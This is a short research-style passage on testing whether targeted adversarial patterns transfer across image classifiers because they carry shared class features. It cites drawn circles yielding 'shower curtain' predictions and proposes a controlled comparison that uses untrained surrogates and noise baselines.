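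Drawn patterns complicate the use of targeted transfer as a test. Qilong Zhang and colleagues drew repeated circles without class features from a surrogate model, yet "shower curtain" was a common wrong label on nearly all their target models. Agreement on a label can therefore show that the target models share a learned feature without showing that the pattern came from a source that had learned anything.

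In a fairer test, researchers would choose the labels in advance, including some with a simple texture, such as "shower curtain", and some with a distinctive shape, such as "sea lion". They would compare drawn patterns, patterns from untrained surrogates and data-free patterns from trained ones, all at the same budget and on the same targets. If only the patterns from trained surrogates made other architectures predict "sea lion", that would be strong evidence that those patterns carry shared class features. If drawn patterns matched them on "shower curtain" but not on "sea lion", simple textures would explain the first label and learned shapes the second. Researchers would also need to compare each result with noise of the same spatial frequencies, because models predict some labels more often than others even when the input contains no object.
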